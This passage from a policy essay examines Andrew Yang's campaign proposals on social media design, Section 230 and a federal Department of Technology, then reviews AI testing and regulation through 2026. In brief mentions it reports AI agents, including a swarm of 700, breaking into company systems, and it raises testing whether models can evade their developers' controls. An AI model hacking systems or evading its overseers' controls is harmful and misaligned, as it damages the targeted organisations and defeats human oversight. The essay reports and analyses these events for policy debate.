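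The experiments support Yang's rules on autoplay and hours more than those on likes and notifications. But almost all the participants were adults, and a 13-year-old may respond differently to a limit that someone else imposes. The mixed results also strengthen Techdirt's objection, because a department that acted on the expert opinion of 2019 would probably have hidden likes first. The department could have reduced that risk by requiring platforms to run randomized tests and publish the results before it made a rule permanent.

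### Does social media harm teenagers?

Yang blamed smartphones and social media for an "unprecedented surge" in teenage depression, anxiety and suicide. His main evidence was that these problems had increased as phones spread. NetChoice responded by citing a study that found no link between social media and teenagers' mental health. Gillespie compared Yang's alarm to the 1990s panic over the cartoon *Beavis and Butt-head*.

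Later research has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. In May 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on nearly 12,000 American children followed from age nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above the child's usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but depressive symptoms did not predict a later rise in social media use. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because unhappy children go online more. University of Manchester researchers, however, followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Their results drew wide attention in January 2026, as Britain debated a social media ban for under-16s. Both studies were observational, so something else in the children's lives could explain either result.

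The largest experiment, published in 2025, involved about 35,000 adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.04 would move an average person past fewer than 2 percent of the population. In *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Reason, 2025), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson objected that the survey questions were not clinically validated and that one can learn little about ordinary use from the weeks before an election. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed the experiment.

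A tiny average effect could still hide serious harm to a few people, and the Instagram benefit appeared mainly among women under 25, the group closest to the teenage girls Yang worried about most. Leaving a network may also do little for one person while all their friends remain on it. Overall, the evidence supports concern about some heavy users better than it supports Yang's claim that technology was "potentially destroying the psyches of a generation".

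Belgroun and colleagues argue that governments should act before the science is settled. They cite the writer James Williams, who compared waiting for proof to asking whether an approaching army really has bullets. This argument is more persuasive for rules that impose little burden. Turning autoplay off by default is a very small burden, because anyone who misses it can turn it back on. Checking every user's age is much more burdensome and calls for stronger evidence.

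### Algorithms and Section 230

Yang also proposed requiring any platform that carried political ads or let people share news stories to publish its algorithms or disclose them confidentially to the department. This would cover almost every social network. The campaign separately promised to work with companies on algorithms that would reduce the spread of misinformation and material designed to polarize people.

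Binion (2019), in *Andrew Yang Proposes Making Social Media Algorithms Subject to Federal Approval*, asked who in government would decide what counts as polarizing, and what would stop a later administration from using the same power against its critics. The headline overstates the plan, which required disclosure, not approval. But the worry is reasonable, because a department that could inspect a company's algorithm and regulate its autoplay, notifications and recommendations could press in many ways for changes it had no legal power to order. Disclosure would also reveal less than Yang may have expected, because a recommendation system learns most of its behavior from data, and its code alone would not show inspectors which posts it promotes.

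Yang promised to make Section 230 reflect that large technology companies "act as publishers without any of the responsibility", but he never explained how. A spokesperson told The Verge only that Yang would work with Congress and others to amend the law (*Andrew Yang wants to tax digital ads*, 2019).

Yang also misdescribed Section 230, claiming in his plan that it absolves platforms of all responsibility for what they publish. As Techdirt pointed out, the law leaves responsibility with whoever created the content and protects platforms only from certain kinds of liability. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of someone else's words, even if the site removes some posts and keeps others, and it does not divide companies into platforms and publishers. Binion warned that without this protection, sites might delete far too much or stop moderating altogether.

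Yang could have made the better argument that a platform is responsible for deciding to recommend a user's post to a million people, even though it didn't write the post. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in a case against TikTok, ruling that Section 230 did not protect the company's own recommendations. But if recommendations are a platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect them instead.

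### Laws since the campaign

No country has created a Department of the Attention Economy, but several governments have adopted rules like those Yang proposed. Australia went further than his proposal by requiring major platforms, since December 10, 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026, its government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure does not measure how many children opened new accounts or whether they felt better. Children can still watch YouTube without logging in, and the law does not ban autoplay.

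The European Union has focused on design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night. This closely resembles the review of design choices that Yang described to The New York Times, except that an existing regulator is carrying it out.

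In the United States, the states have led in regulating social media. California passed a law in 2024 that bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behavior unless a parent agrees. The law also restricted notifications at night and during school hours, and hid like counts by default. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the limits on notifications. In September 2025, an appeals court blocked the rule on likes as a restriction on speech but declined to block the limits on feeds. Virginia limited under-16s to one hour a day on each app unless a parent changes the limit, and NetChoice challenged that law too.

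Lawsuits over harm offer another route. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by blaming features such as infinite scroll and autoplay instead of what other users had posted.

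## Government capacity to understand and regulate AI

Yang wanted the government to find the dangers of AI before anyone was hurt and could sue, because he thought some of them might be irreversible. The Yang campaign's *Department of Technology* said that technology could bring new prosperity but could also disrupt economies and, if experts such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were right, "destroy humanity". Yang held this view well before his November 2019 technology plan. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots*, published in December 2018, he called AI a "possible existential threat" and described the department he wanted to create.

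The campaign said innovation "shouldn't be stopped, but it should be monitored and analyzed". It proposed a cabinet-level Department of Technology, based in Silicon Valley and focused at first on AI, to follow new developments, assess their risks and write guidance. Government experts and leading companies would form a partnership to identify threats and suggest ways to reduce them. Yang wanted the secretary to be "a real technologist that other technologists admire and respect", not an administrator or politician. Such a person would know what to ask the companies. But running a cabinet department is mostly administration, and a secretary who values the industry's admiration may hesitate to overrule it.

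Monitoring would also not be enough to meet the campaign's goals. Yang wanted the government to understand AI's effects fully before people adopted it widely, but a company can offer a new model to millions of people in a day. The campaign's proposal gave the department's experts no power to delay a model they thought was too dangerous to release. *Department of Technology*, a later version of the proposal from the Forward Party, which Yang founded, partly addresses this by giving the department regulatory powers over the technology sector.

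### The Office of Technology Assessment

In May 2019 Yang told VentureBeat (2019) that the government was "clearly 24 years behind" on technology because it had eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. The figure is the time since the office closed. It was a good slogan, but the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had kept studying technology, and the OTA had never advised the executive branch. Yang's better evidence was Congress's questioning of Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018, when one senator asked how Facebook stayed in business if its users didn't pay.

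Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. At its height it had about 140 permanent staff, who drew on many outside experts. It produced about 750 studies in all. The Benton Institute's *Why Congress Needs to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* puts its budget at $20 million a year and notes that its staff were also on call to help any member. In 1983 the OTA found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening job applicants, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them.

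The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, did a different job from an executive department. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles too remote a prospect to guide policy. President Reagan had proposed a missile defense the year before, and officials who worked for him could not easily have published the same conclusion. But the OTA could not compel anyone to act. If a company were about to release a model that could break into hospital computers, a Department of Technology could test the model and, if a law authorized it, delay the release. A revived OTA could advise Congress on whether to pass that law and, later, whether the department was using it well.

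The OTA closed after Republicans won Congress in 1994 on a promise of smaller government. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to cut spending, and Congress's own budget was an easy place to begin. Critics also complained that the office duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late. Slowness would be a much bigger problem with AI, because an 18-month study would describe models that developers had already replaced. A revived office would therefore need to rely more on short reports and direct advice.

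Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million for this, but the final spending law that December left the money out. Elizabeth Warren also had a plan to reinstate the OTA, which she presented as a way to make Congress less dependent on lobbyists, according to MediaWell. Congress has instead relied on its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which set up a science and technology team in January 2019. That team does much of the OTA's old work, which weakens the case for a separate office, though the team is one part of a large agency with many other duties.

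Yang's plan called for a budget large enough to draw talent away from the private sector, but people who advise Congress can study only what companies let them see. In the May 2019 interview, Yang suggested that the government might contribute capital to AI companies in exchange for "a bead on what's happening at the frontier". He also called President Trump's American AI Initiative, an executive order from that February, "better than nothing", but said it mostly assigned tasks to agencies that employed few of the best AI researchers.

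Yang did not say how much the government would invest or whether it would receive shares, a board seat or a right to inspect unreleased models. A company with plenty of private money could refuse the investment, and a government that owns part of a company has a financial reason not to slow it down. A law requiring every developer of powerful models to disclose its work would avoid both problems.

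### The case against a separate department

Techdirt, which mocked almost everything else in Yang's plan, approved of reviving the OTA but thought a Department of Technology made no sense. It compared the idea to companies appointing "Chief Digital Officers" in the early 2000s, which treated digital work as a separate function like marketing. It argued that every part of government needs to understand technology, and that a dedicated department would imply that only one does.

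This objection is right about many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews software that reads medical scans, and road-safety regulators are better placed than Silicon Valley technologists to set rules for driverless trucks. The objection is less convincing for general-purpose models, which the same company may sell to hospitals, banks and armies. Health and transport regulators are not the natural bodies to test whether such a model can write malware or evade its developer's controls, and it would be wasteful for each agency to hire its own specialists to do so. The Forward Party's version also partly answers the objection by making the department responsible for ensuring that other departments have the technical knowledge they need.

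Yang's plan included two new technology departments whose responsibilities would have overlapped. The Department of Technology would have monitored YouTube's recommendation system because it runs on AI, while the Department of the Attention Economy would have received the algorithm and decided how many videos YouTube could recommend. Yang 2020 never explained how the two departments would divide the work.

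### Racing China and cooperating with it

At the Democratic debate in Atlanta on November 20, 2019, Yang named AI as one of the main threats of the century, along with climate change, loose nuclear material, military drones and non-state actors. According to VentureBeat's *Buttigieg and Yang say AI is essential to U.S. national security*, he warned that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", which had more data and was spending billions of dollars to subsidize AI.

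This argument fits awkwardly with his plan for data ownership. In May he had attributed China's advantage in data partly to its lax privacy rules. His plan would have required consent before any company could collect data, making data harder for American developers to obtain. He could have replied that people who owned their data would sell it to many companies, as the economists Jones and Tonetti argued, but this would help only if enough people agreed to sell.

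Yang also proposed a World Data Organization in the debate, "like a WTO for data". The political scientist Ian Bremmer described a fuller version in *Why we need a World Data Organization. Now*, in which the United States, Europe, Japan and other democracies would agree on rules for AI, privacy and intellectual property, with a permanent secretariat and a way to settle disputes. Bremmer hoped that China would eventually join to gain access to Western consumers. Yang told Radio Iowa in January 2020 that his organization would penalize countries that broke its standards, but he didn't explain whether China would be a member or its main target.

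Others imagined quite different organizations. A commentator in GZERO Media's *As technology and A.I. evolve, do we need a WTO for data?* was unsure what Yang meant, but liked the idea of shared databases that would help researchers keep up with Google and Facebook. Reason's *Do We Need a World Data Organization?* found some merit in a club of open countries that would resist governments trying to restrict data flows across borders. That aim could conflict with Bremmer's, because strict privacy rules sometimes stop data from crossing borders.

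The penalties would have been difficult too. GZERO Media (2019) pointed out that even Western countries disagreed about how to balance privacy against Silicon Valley's profits. The World Trade Organization enforces its rulings by letting the winner of a dispute raise tariffs on the loser. Three weeks after the debate, its appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Cory (2026) testified that China pursues its own influence over data rules abroad by setting norms and building institutions.

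On January 30, 2020, four days before the Iowa caucuses, Yang urged the United States to lead a global ban on the use of autonomous weapons. He also shared *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which small drones find and kill people by recognizing their faces. VentureBeat reported his proposal and noted his promise that his first call as president would be to China, partly to work together on AI. A ban would be hard to verify, because the same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. But China had said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, so the two countries had something to negotiate.

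Yang believed that leading in AI would make this kind of cooperation easier. He told MIT Technology Review that a country could more easily avoid an arms race as "one of the leaders at the table" than when another country was far ahead. This is plausible, since a country that is far behind has little to offer in return for a rival's restraint. But Chinese officials can reason the same way. If each government refuses to negotiate until it is ahead, they will never negotiate, because they can't both be ahead. Yang's argument works better if he meant rough equality. His written answers to the Council on Foreign Relations suggest he could have accepted this. In them he said a rising China was not a direct threat as long as the United States was strong at home, although he also wanted to "outcompete" it in technology.

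Yang told Radio Iowa that the AI developers he knew felt pressure to go as fast as possible because they were competing with each other and with China. They expected that one of them would eventually do something "really, really problematic", and they asked the government for guardrails. Their request was reasonable, because a company that spends six extra months testing a model loses ground to those that don't, so it may welcome a rule that makes everyone wait.

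However, an American rule would not make Chinese companies wait. The United States would need either an agreement with China or a lead long enough to allow time for testing. Yang's argument is probably strongest if it relies on such a lead. If American developers were a year ahead, they would still be ahead after six months of testing. But the subsidies he favored might prompt China to spend more too, in which case both countries would move faster and the American lead would not grow.

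Three weeks after Yang's debate answer, Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*. They agreed with him that China's strengths were a serious concern, but asked what the two countries were racing toward. Machine learning is a collection of methods that can recognize objects in images or compose symphonies, and it isn't clear what winning at all of it would mean. They wanted the United States to stay ahead and to hold talks with China and Russia on AI safety and the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. They thought that seeing AI as an arms race would make it harder to share data and software for purposes such as disaster relief.

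Yang also wanted both leadership and talks, so the disagreement was largely about language. But the language matters, because a president who has told voters that the country is losing an arms race will find it harder to make concessions to the other side.

Pascal and Hwang's claim that AI is "not a strategic weapon" has held up less well. They expected AI to improve existing military equipment only gradually for the foreseeable future. In 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Agents that can do this could threaten a rival's infrastructure, which gives governments more reason both to race and to talk. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since publicly called for slower AI development, much as Yang's friends had privately asked for guardrails.

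### Testing AI in 2026

The United States still has no Department of Technology. The closest thing is a small center within the Commerce Department's NIST, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and research. Under its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. These let the government test models before and after release, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains, and companies may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed.

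This is much of what Yang hoped to buy with public capital, and the agreements are the kind of partnership his campaign proposed. But the agreements are voluntary, and the center is small. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, put the center's fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, which is half of the OTA's old budget, or about a quarter after adjusting for inflation.

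The center also has trouble staying independent. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies, the White House completed its own voluntary framework for testing whether models can hack. A month later, it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Members of Congress who want to know whether the tests are any good therefore have to rely largely on the administration or the companies. This is a strong argument for reviving the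 OTA alongside any executive department, as Yang proposed, provided that Congress also gave it access to the results.

The government can act forcefully on AI without a dedicated agency. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, because officials thought their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that defined no risk thresholds and gave them no options between inaction and a shutdown. He and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful models. Such a law would supply some of the emergency powers missing from the department Yang originally proposed, but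 officials would still need enough expertise to know when to use them.

Private groups also test AI models. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have tested OpenAI's, sometimes before release. This gives outsiders some of the early view of new models that Yang wanted for the government, but only when the company agrees. Private evaluators can only report what they find, whereas a bank must admit examiners by law, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

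Yang's position has moved from monitoring AI toward restraining it. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and he told Vanham (2023), in *‘You can’t trust A.I.’*, that safeguards should ideally be the responsibility of governments. By March 2026 he wanted to tax AI instead of labor. However, Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, quoted the entrepreneur Zak Kidd's objection that it is hard to separate the work of a company's AI from that of its employees.
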